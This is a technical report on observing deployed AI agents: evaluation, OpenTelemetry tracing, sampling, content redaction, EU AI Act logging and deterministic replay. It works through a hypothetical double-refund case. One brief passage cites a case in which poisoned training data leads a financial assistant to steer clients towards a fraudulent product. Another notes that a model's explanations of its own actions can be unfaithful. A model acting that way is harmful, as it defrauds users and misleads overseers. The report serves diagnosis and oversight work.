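# Evaluation, tracing and interpretability for deployed AI systems

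## What there is to observe in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a trained model in use by people, together with the software, instructions, tools and data around it. Examples include customer-service agents, coding assistants and credit-scoring services. When a system does something its operator did not want, engineers can give it tasks and grade the results (evaluation) or read a record of the steps it took (tracing). If they have the model itself, they can also measure the numbers it computes while producing an answer (interpretability). How much these methods help depends on which part of the system went wrong and whether the engineers have access to that part.

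### One request, layer by layer

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that handles 20,000 conversations a day. In about 1 in 200 of them, or roughly 100 a day, the agent refunds the same purchase twice. The agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The shop does not own the model but uses it through an API, an interface that lets the shop's program send text to another company's computers and get text back.

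A customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived broken. Her message goes first to the harness (some researchers call it a scaffold), which is the shop's own code around the model. The harness builds a prompt from the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and a passage on damaged goods from the shop's policy documents. It sends the prompt to the model provider, where serving software picks a machine, runs the model and returns the output.

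The first output is probably a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function such as "issue refund" and gives an order number and an amount. The model only produces this text. The harness carries out the call on the shop's payment system, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message for the customer. A request about one broken kettle may take five or six model calls, and reconstructing them later requires a trace, a linked record of every operation.

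The double refund could have started almost anywhere on this route, and the shop's accounts would look the same in each case. The customer may have complained in two separate chats. The harness may have sent a refund call again after a network delay, or the payment system may have paid out but reported an error. The policy passage may be out of date. Or the model may have produced a second refund call even though the prompt already contained the confirmation of the first.

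### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. "Refund" might be one token and an order number several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. In "The kettle is broken and I want to send it back", the vector for "it" can therefore come to contain information about the kettle. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

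The model uses the last layer's activation at the end of the text to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains this random selection for the company's Claude models. Because the selection is random, the same prompt can lead to different replies.

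Training sets the model's weights, numbers that stay the same from one request to the next, while the model computes new activations each time. To use round figures for illustration, a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers would produce 180,000 activations, or 1.4 billion numbers, in a conversation of 3,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, the invented shop's conversations would fill about 58 terabytes a day, which is a good reason not to store activations routinely.

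*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI incident by how fast it disappears, and puts activations in the fastest group because the next request may overwrite them. But anyone who has the weights and has saved the exact tokens can reproduce the activations, apart from small numerical differences, by running those tokens through the model again.

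### When the model gets the blame

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all in the product around the model. One reduced how much the model reasons by default before it answers. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent lost the text that explained its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The last change added a system-prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Each change reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The deletion bug had got past code review, automated tests and the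 staff's own use of the product, and engineers took over a week to find it.

Serving software can produce the same impression. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. A separate fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, and Thai words appeared in English answers. A compiler bug could also drop the most probable token from consideration. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

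*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers spent a week investigating complaints about the coding agent Codex and found several small problems rather than one large fault. Codex performed slightly worse on some older hardware. Quality fell each time the harness replaced a long conversation with a summary, which was happening in more sessions. A sampling bug made replies switch language mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Users had also been connecting more external tools to the agent, so its input had changed too.

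Faults between tools can be as mundane as a mismatched field name. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund workflow in which one step passes on a field named "reason" but the refund service requires "refund_reason_code", so the service rejects the request. To the customer, the assistant seems unable to manage a simple refund, even though an earlier step had approved it.

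The effect of the harness alone is harder to determine than these cases suggest. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) held one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code on the same 50 software bugs, twice per release. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, while tokens used per task rose by over 70%. They attribute the swings in the success rate to the harness because the two runs gave the same outcome on 87.7% of tasks. That level of agreement seems too low to support their conclusion. By a rough calculation, chance alone would spread 35 identical releases over about ten percentage points, so much of the sixteen-point range may be noise. The rise in token use is better supported.

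*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which five harnesses around one model differed by 27.4 points, but notes that nobody had measured whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same one. A gap is more convincing when its mechanism is visible. In the paper's own tests with one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below two others, and the deficit was associated with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue.

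### What happened, how often, and why

Complaints about a system tend to mix these questions. The question of what happened is about one conversation, and records can settle it if they include the content of each step as well as its status. Wang and colleagues describe an expenses agent that files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, while every operation in the trace completes successfully. A trace of a double refund at the invented shop would likewise show no error, only two refund calls and two confirmations.

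Measuring how often the double refund happens requires many conversations. If it happens in 1 in 200, a tester who tries 50 conversations has a 78% chance of seeing no double refund, and needs about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Outsiders with enough records can measure how often a behaviour occurs. InfoQ (2026) reported on Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of Claude Code, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. Her counts established that the behaviour had changed, but it took engineers who had the code and could alter it to find the three changes responsible.

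The cause of a failure is hard to determine. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that a single failed run may reflect a real defect, an unlucky draw of tokens, a condition in the environment or some mixture of these, and that developers may be unable to tell which.

Suppose the shop finds that 80 of a day's 100 double refunds followed a timeout, meaning a payment call that got no answer in the time allowed, and that only 400 of the 20,000 conversations had a timeout. The rate of double refunds is then 20% with a timeout and 0.1% without. This difference doesn't establish that timeouts cause double refunds. Long conversations contain more payment calls and so more timeouts, and they may also be the ones in which the harness trims the first refund out of the prompt. If so, the trimming could be causing the double refunds, and the timeouts might have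 no effect. Engineers need an experiment to find out. They can run saved conversations many times against a dummy payment system, inserting the timeout in half of the runs and keeping everything else the same. If double refunds are more common in that half, the timeout is a cause.

The Codex investigation contains both kinds of evidence. Tibo reports a statistical analysis that related hourly user retention to hardware, software version, operating system and other features. It gave some support to the suspicion about older machines, but the more direct evidence came from running the same evaluations on each type of hardware. The team also found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions in the prompt, which could easily have been mistaken for the cause, but concluded after further analysis that they did no harm. Evaluations also showed no harm from web search or two months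 of prompt changes. At Anthropic, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with a 25-word limit in place. They had added the limit to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, but the drop was the same for its predecessor.

A fix that works is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems. For example, if the shop blocks any second refund on the same order, the double refunds will stop no matter what was causing them.

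A shortcut is to ask the agent. Asked why it refunded the kettle twice, it might reply that the first refund appeared to have failed. This explanation is plausible because it fits the events, and a manager would probably accept it. It is faithful only if the apparent failure led to the second refund. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful because the model generates it like any other text, token by token from the prompt, and nothing guarantees that it matches the earlier computation. In a Claude Code session with the deletion bug, even the written reasoning behind earlier steps was missing from the prompt. This explanation, too, can be tested by changing the input. If the agent refunds twice just as often when the first confirmation is unmistakable, the apparent failure does not explain the behaviour.

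Explanations based on a model's internals have to meet the same standard. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat findings from activations and training data as indicators, not automatic proof of cause, because in large models the techniques are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently.

### Who can see what

Most of these tests depend on what the operator can access, which varies. Some developers publish their models' weights, and an operator who downloads and runs them can see much more than a customer using an API.

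| | Business calling a model through an API | Operator running open weights | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool calls | Yes, if its harness records them | Yes, if its harness records them | Whatever passes through its servers, subject to privacy controls |
| Full written reasoning | Often only a summary, or nothing | Yes | Yes, subject to privacy controls |
| Activations | No | Yes, with software to capture them | Yes, with software to capture them |
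| Training data | No | Seldom, apart from data it added itself | Yes |

The invented shop is in the first column. It can observe its own tools better than anyone else can, because it can check its own accounts to see whether the money left. The developer sees only the text that the harness sends, and sometimes can't see even that. Anthropic reported that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining some of the conversations they needed in 2025.

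The shop sees little of the model, though. Written reasoning is the text a model produces before its answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, API customers get at most a summary of it, which many models leave out by default. The shop may learn of a fault on the provider's side from a status page. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice of 27 October, listed three affected API services in its first minutes and gave no cause.

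The literature sorts these positions into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but uses the terms inconsistently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define grey-box access as access to logs, prompts and tool records but not the model, which is what the shop has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which is about outside evaluators, uses the term only for partial access to internals, such as some activations or token probabilities. By that definition, the shop has black-box access. An operator of open weights fits neither scheme neatly, because it has the whole model but usually none of its training data.

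Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, which holds the training data, links the behaviour to poisoned examples, a finding they grade as high confidence. The firm can show from its own records that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which they grade as medium confidence. A regulator who has only the outputs cannot distinguish a fault in the model from one in its input, so they grade its confidence as low. These grades are stipulated, and the high grade is hard to reconcile with the paper's caution about internal techniques. The ordering is still reasonable, and it implies that the firm, which encounters the harm first, lacks the evidence most likely to explain it.

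Developers also miss some of a system's behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that may not appear in controlled testing. In both Anthropic episodes, users complained before the company's own evaluations detected the problem.

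## How an execution trace is recorded

To find out why a customer got two refunds for one kettle, engineers at the invented shop first need to know which operations ran, in what order and with what result. A trace contains this information only if someone has written instrumentation, which is code that records operations as they happen. Instrumentation produces a span, or timed entry, for each model call, tool call or other step that its developers thought to cover.

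### Spans, parents and context

Each span has a name, start and end times, a status and a set of attributes, which are named values such as a token count. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it (its parent) and an identifier for the whole trace. Storage software gathers the spans with the same trace identifier and follows the parent links to build a tree. The span at the top has no parent and covers the whole task.

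Within one program, the tracing library keeps the current span's identifiers in memory and uses them to set the parent of each new span. When one program calls another, it sends the identifiers with the request, usually in an HTTP header named `traceparent`, which the W3C Trace Context standard defines. The header contains a version number, a 16-byte trace identifier, the 8-byte identifier of the calling span and a byte of flags, one of which indicates whether the caller is recording the trace. A payment service that receives the header can create its own span, record the caller's span as the parent and send the new span to the same storage.

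The tree breaks wherever a program fails to pass the header on. Programs beyond that point start new traces that aren't linked to the original request. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. One tracing product can record both the agent's side and the tool server's side of an MCP call, but it shows them as one path only if context passes between them.

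A conversation of several messages may produce several traces, which engineers can join through a conversation identifier. If the customer complained about her kettle in two separate chats, each chat will have a different identifier, and only the order number connects the refunds. The shop's developers would have to add the order number to the spans themselves. A change to the specification of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing project, should make this easier. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), once the libraries for each programming language support the change, a program will be able to set an attribute once for a scope, and every span in that scope will inherit it.

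### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry supplies libraries that produce spans, a protocol for sending them, and a program called the Collector that processes them on the way to storage. It also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and attributes. In its conventions for generative AI, a call to a chat model is named `chat`, a search through documents `retrieval`, a tool call `execute_tool`, and a run of an agent `invoke_agent`. The span's name is this operation name followed by the name of the model, tool or agent, as in `execute_tool issue_refund`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives one span kind to agents that run in the caller's process and another to remote agent services, whose inner steps the caller can't record.

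These are the attributes that matter most in an investigation, with the requirement levels from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Attribute | Content | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of operation | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model the caller asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that answered | Recommended |
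| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens in the prompt and in the reply | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped | Recommended |
| `error.type` | Class of error, such as `timeout` | Required if the operation failed |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool that ran | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Identifier of this tool call | Recommended if available |
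| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What went into the tool and came out | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text of the prompt and the reply | Opt-in |

These values can help even without the text. A finish reason of `length` means that the reply hit its output limit, a problem that accompanied OpenCode's lower scores in the harness comparison. Input tokens normally rise between model calls as the conversation grows, so a sudden fall suggests that the harness removed something, as Claude Code did with its old reasoning. If the two model names differ, the provider may have used a different model from the one requested. Comparing the names probably would not have exposed Anthropic's routing error, because the wrong servers were still running the model that customers had requested.

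The names are still provisional. Datadog reported that release 1.42.0 of the general conventions, in June 2026, moved the generative AI part to its own repository so that it could develop at its own pace, and left deprecated stubs behind. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to the new repository, and the attribute list in its *Gen AI* page marks each current entry as moved. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that on 21 August the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release.

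Older and newer versions of the conventions also coexist. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* said that existing instrumentation should keep emitting names from version 1.36 or earlier unless a user switches on the new ones. Two services in one trace can therefore use different names for the same thing while both follow the conventions.

Many libraries don't follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. In the conference talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) ranked the libraries that claim to emit OpenTelemetry data. By his account, Langfuse and OpenInference replace the standard names with their own. Spring AI uses the right names but sends every value as text, so a token count of 42 arrives as the string "42". OpenLIT attaches tool calls to the parent span as attributes, when each should have its own span. When a name doesn't match, the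 dashboard shows a zero instead of an error message. Groves calls the ranking personal, and he works for Datadog, which sells storage and dashboards for this data. His advice to inspect the raw spans is still sound. Even his own slides give `gen_ai.usage.total_tokens` as an example of a correct name, though it isn't in OpenTelemetry's list.

### The refund agent's trace

Here is the trace of one double refund at the invented shop. The span in the top row is the parent of all the others.

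| Span | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund_agent` | 0.0 | 10.3 | Completed |
| `chat` | 0.0 | 1.2 | Asks for an order lookup |
| `execute_tool look_up_order` | 1.2 | 0.3 | Succeeded |
| `chat` | 1.5 | 1.1 | Asks for a refund |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | 2.6 | 5.0 | Error: `timeout` |
| `chat` | 7.6 | 1.3 | Asks for a refund |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | 8.9 | 0.5 | Succeeded |
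| `chat` | 9.4 | 0.9 | Replies to the customer |

The trace shows that the model issued the retry. A model call sits between the two refund calls, and the refund spans have different tool call identifiers. If the harness had automatically resent the request after a network delay, there would be no model call in between.

The first refund went through, but the trace does not show it. The harness timed out after five seconds, before the payment service's confirmation arrived, and the shop had not instrumented the payment service, so the trace holds only the harness's side of the exchange. An engineer reading only the trace would count one failed refund and one successful refund. With instrumentation and the `traceparent` header, the payment service would have added a child span under the first refund call, perhaps ending at 8.1 seconds, half a second after its parent, with a status of success.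 Without that span, the shop has to check its accounts to find out that the first refund succeeded.

A missing span is always ambiguous in this way. A 10 November post on the OpenTelemetry blog (2026) makes the same point about dashboards, which can be empty because nothing happened or because a system has stopped reporting.

The trace also doesn't show why the model retried without checking the order again. If the shop had captured content, an engineer could read what the harness told the model after the timeout. "Refund failed" should be more likely to lead to a retry than "no answer, the refund may have gone through." The wording could therefore suggest a cause worth testing, but the text alone can't establish what the model did with it. OpenTelemetry's attribute for the number of reasoning tokens shows that the model reasoned, but not what it wrote. A later section covers how to find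 the faulty step among the seven.

### Recording from inside and from outside

Instrumentation inside an agent usually works by wrapping functions. The wrapper records the start time, calls the original function, then records the result and the end time. Because it runs in the harness, it has direct access to the tool's name, the arguments and the model's reply. The alternative is to intercept traffic at a gateway between the agent and its models or tools, or in the operating system.

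*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, 16 of which deal with producing the logs. Most of the 16 put the recording code inside the agent's software. The survey cites four that intercept at a boundary and only two that combine context from inside the agent with observation from outside. It finds that the logs generally cover inputs, outputs and timings well, but less often record the agent's reasoning, its permissions or the handovers between agents. Someone investigating the double refund might therefore have every tool argument and still not know whether the agent had authority to refund twice.

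For instrumentation inside an application, developers must find places to attach it in each framework, map the framework's operations to the tracing conventions, and repair it when the framework changes. The instrumentation also misses any operation that developers did not wrap. If a tool starts another program that contacts a server, the trace may show only a successful tool call.

Interception avoids changes to the agent's code. AgentSight, one of the surveyed systems, uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentSight observes model traffic at the encryption library and the effects on files and processes at the kernel. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of its own eBPF tool on 30 October 2026. According to OpenTelemetry's feature list, the tool traces calls to OpenAI and Anthropic models, including their contents, and passes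 trace context between services. OpenTelemetry still recommends instrumentation in the code for business events and application-specific attributes, such as "second refund on this order".

A gateway records less than the operating system does, but its records are easier to interpret. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, says a gateway can record models, token counts, delays and errors for all the traffic that passes through it. It does not record planning, document searches, local tools or calls that take another route.

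With interception, it is difficult to connect an observed event to the step that caused it. Wong and Chen's system, ExecWeave, keeps what an agent reports separate from what is observed on the machine, because a tool call that declares a shell command does not prove that the command ran, and a new process does not show which agent requested it. An optional component searches for processes that match a declared command, by default for up to three seconds after it. It links the two only if exactly one process matches, and labels the link as inferred, not causal. In a test where the record lacked the true process but contained a similar one, the component could still link the command to the wrong process.

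ExecWeave's portable collector takes periodic snapshots of the system, so it often misses short-lived processes. Wong and Chen tested this with 30 trials for each setting. The collector caught processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it took snapshots every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it took them every 500 milliseconds. It caught processes lasting about half a second in every trial, even with snapshots every 500 milliseconds.

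They also measured the collector's overhead by running identical jobs with and without it. The jobs wrote, read and hashed files and started other processes.

| Job | Median time without collector | Median time with collector | Median increase within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| Medium | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| Large | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The percentage for the small job mostly reflects start-up time, since the collector added under 0.4 seconds. But the large job took over 2.5 seconds longer, so the collector also slows work after start-up. These jobs test the collector more harshly than an agent like the shop's would, because that agent spends most of its time waiting for a model or a payment service. The figures are also weak evidence about eBPF tools, which work differently. They do show that observing a program from outside does not always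 have low overhead.

None of this would have revealed the first refund, because an operating system can observe only what happens on its own machine. Wong and Chen acknowledge this limit for hosted models and remote MCP servers. Records on the shop's computer could show only that it had contacted the payment service and then stopped waiting.

### How sampling loses rare failures

At eight spans per conversation, the invented shop would produce about 160,000 spans a day. It could keep them all and probably should. Services with far more traffic usually keep a sample, and their sampling method determines which failures they can investigate later.

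In head sampling, the program decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. It typically computes the decision from the trace identifier and passes it to other services in the header's flags, so that they all keep or drop the same traces. This keeps overhead low because programs don't have to record or send the spans of a dropped trace. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation provide a few attributes early enough to be used in the decision, including the operation, provider and requested model. These are all known before the model answers, so the decision can't be based on whether the request fails.

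Suppose the shop keeps 1% of its traces and each conversation produces one trace. It then keeps 200 traces a day, of which one, on average, contains a double refund. On 37% of days, none of the traces it keeps contains a double refund. A failure that happens once a day would enter the sample about once every 100 days.

Tail sampling waits until a trace is complete, or until a set time has passed, and then applies rules to the whole trace to decide whether to keep it. An operator can set up the OpenTelemetry Collector to keep, for example, every trace with an error, every trace longer than ten seconds and 1% of the rest. Tail sampling uses more resources than head sampling because every program must produce and send all its spans, and the Collector must hold them in memory while it waits. Spans that arrive after the decision, or reach a different Collector, can leave a trace incomplete. Long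 agent tasks are also hard to sample this way because an important error may occur an hour after the start.

The bigger weakness is that tail sampling finds only what its rules describe. In the previous section's example, 80 of the day's 100 double refunds followed a timeout and 20 did not. A rule that keeps all 400 conversations with a timeout, plus 1% of the other 19,600, retains all 80 but on average only 0.2 of the 20. Those 20 contain two successful refund calls and no error, so they don't match the rule. After five days, the engineers would have about 400 double refunds with a timeout and one without. They could easily conclude that timeouts explain almost all double refunds, when the true figure is 80%.

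The same sample overrepresents double refunds, which make up about 13% of the retained traces but 0.5% of conversations. To estimate the true rate, the shop has to record the probability with which it kept each trace and weight the trace by the inverse, so that one kept with 1% probability counts as 100. Anyone who grades sampled conversations needs the same correction. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no traces in the sample. For this failure, a better rule is to keep every trace in which money moves, but the shop would have to know in advance that refunds need special treatment.

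### Content, redaction and retention

Operators decide separately whether a trace contains the customer's words. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. An operator can put them on the spans, but OpenTelemetry considers this suitable mainly for testing environments or where volumes are manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. For production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. Engineers can then use the traces to investigate delays without reading anyone's messages.

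Separate storage can also preserve content that sampling would lose. OpenTelemetry describes a hook, which is an operator-supplied function that receives the content before it leaves the program. Instrumentation that supports the hook should call it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. If the sampler drops the span, the span's reference to the content is lost too, so the stored text needs its own trace or conversation identifier. Before the move to the new repository, the conventions did not yet define a common way to record such references.

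The hook can also change the content, so it is a good place to redact (remove) personal or secret information. Redacting later in the pipeline leaves the original text in more places. TrueFoundry's gateway, for example, has a setting that removes request contents when it exports traces, but Wang warns that operators should still check the traces' other attributes. Tool calls can contain personal information as well as messages. A refund tool's arguments may include a name and an account number, and its result may include an address.

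Redaction can also remove information that engineers need. If the shop replaces every order number with the same placeholder, engineers can no longer tell whether two refunds were for the same purchase. The shop can instead replace each number with a code computed from the number and a secret key, so that the same number always produces the same code. This protects the numbers less than deleting them would, because anyone with the key can compute the code for a guessed number and check whether it matches. A redacted prompt also differs from the one the model received, which limits how exactly engineers can rerun the case.

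Choosing how long to keep traces involves a similar compromise. If the shop deletes content after 14 days and a customer later notices the second refund on a monthly statement, the trace may still show two refund calls, but not what the model had read before the second. Keeping everything for a year would help in such cases but would expose more people's messages if someone broke into the storage. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A sensible arrangement is to delete most content early, keep timings and token counts longer, and keep the full record of any conversation under investigation.

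### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets minimum logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI for credit scoring and recruitment. The invented refund agent probably falls outside that class.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and they must support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

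As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Companies should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original dates.

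The EU AI Act does not require systems to record traces or prompts, or to use a particular file format. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. A bank with a credit-scoring system has to decide for itself which events to log to serve the Act's purposes. If it logged only a 1% sample of applications, it would have no record of most of the applicants it turned down, and it would have trouble defending that choice.

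## Reproducing a failure: replay, randomness and unannounced changes

The trace of the double refund shows a retry after a timeout. Engineers at the invented shop want to rerun the conversation to find out whether the timeout caused the double refund, but they may get a different result even with an identical prompt.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Serving software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and converts them to probabilities. Token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ gets the probability exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Suppose after the timeout the token that starts a refund call has a logit of 2, the token that starts an order lookup has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then starts a refund call 73% of the time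 at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

Temperature 0 should therefore produce the same reply every time, but in practice it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which an open-weight Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed partway through a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

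The differences start with rounding. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and a different order can slightly change a logit. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and it then generates the rest of its output from different text.

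A customer's reply can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes requests together in batches, and the programs that run on its graphics processors (GPUs), known as kernels, divide up their sums in whatever way is fastest for the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. For a single request, two processors might share the work and compute (a+b)+(c+d), while in a larger batch, one processor might add all four in sequence. A common explanation is that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets identical bits every time.

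*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can also change a model's replies, especially with reasoning models, where a small early difference can alter a long chain of thought.

### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

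SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source serving programs, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang with an average slowdown of 34%, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Each request can include a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so replies can also be repeatable above temperature 0. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still labels its version beta. DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model.

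The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. *LLM-42* (2026) added one request that needed deterministic output to ten that didn't, and throughput for the whole batch fell by 56% because all eleven had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues' system keeps most of the fast kernels. It processes each prompt separately and then pads the batch to a constant size while the model writes its replies. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of a system using batch-invariant kernels.

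These deterministic modes don't guarantee identical results for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the logits from vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches under every kind of variation. However, a mismatch in a logit's last bits often doesn't change the chosen token. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so operators should check the list before relying on the mode.

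The invented shop can't switch on any of these modes because the provider runs the server, so the shop has to treat each reply as one draw from a range of possible replies.

### What a replay needs

Replay means running a recorded task again from a chosen point, with or without a change. Even Zhao and colleagues' system guarantees identical output only for the same weights, settings, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and their data, so the shop should store the following:

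| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name and the date of the call |
| Prompt | The final text sent, including tool descriptions and policy passages |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit, reasoning level and any seed |
| Tool results | The exact text returned, including error messages, and its timing |
| Environment | Order and payment records at the start, the date, and harness and tool versions |

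Storing only the prompt's template is not enough, because someone may have since edited the policy documents that filled it. An operator of open weights should also record the hardware and serving software, neither of which the shop can see.

Engineers then choose between recorded and live tool results. With recorded results, the harness answers each tool call with the stored text, so no money moves and the tools can't introduce new differences. But the recording covers only the calls the agent made the first time. If the agent now looks up the order after the timeout, no stored result shows the order's status at that moment. The engineers should stop the run there and note that the agent checked first.

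A replay with live tools lets the agent take any path, but on the real payment system it could issue a third refund. The order also now shows two refunds, so an agent that looks it up may behave quite differently. The shop therefore needs a dummy payment system that it can reset before each run. Recorded results are usually enough to study one decision, including whether a suspected step caused the failure, but replaying a whole task requires working tools.

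### Estimating a failure probability

A single replay gives little information about how often a random failure occurs. Suppose the engineers restore the prompt as it stood just after the timeout and generate the next output 200 times. If 46 outputs contain a request for a second refund, the estimated probability is 23%. The standard error of a proportion *p* estimated from *n* runs is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). Here it is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 29%.

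They then change the tool's message from "refund failed" to "no answer, the refund may have gone through" and get a second refund in 18 of 200 outputs, or 9%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 7 to 21 percentage points, so the wording affects this decision. The result applies to one conversation, so the engineers would need to repeat the test on others before assuming it holds generally.

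If no failure occurs in *n* replays, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% for a hundred replays. The rate may also change with server load, so replays at a quiet hour may not reproduce a failure that occurred at a busy one.

Even with deterministic inference, an operator has to repeat runs with different seeds to estimate a probability, because 200 runs with the same seed would be identical. Determinism does let anyone who saves the seed of a failing run reproduce it as often as they like.

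### Fault injection

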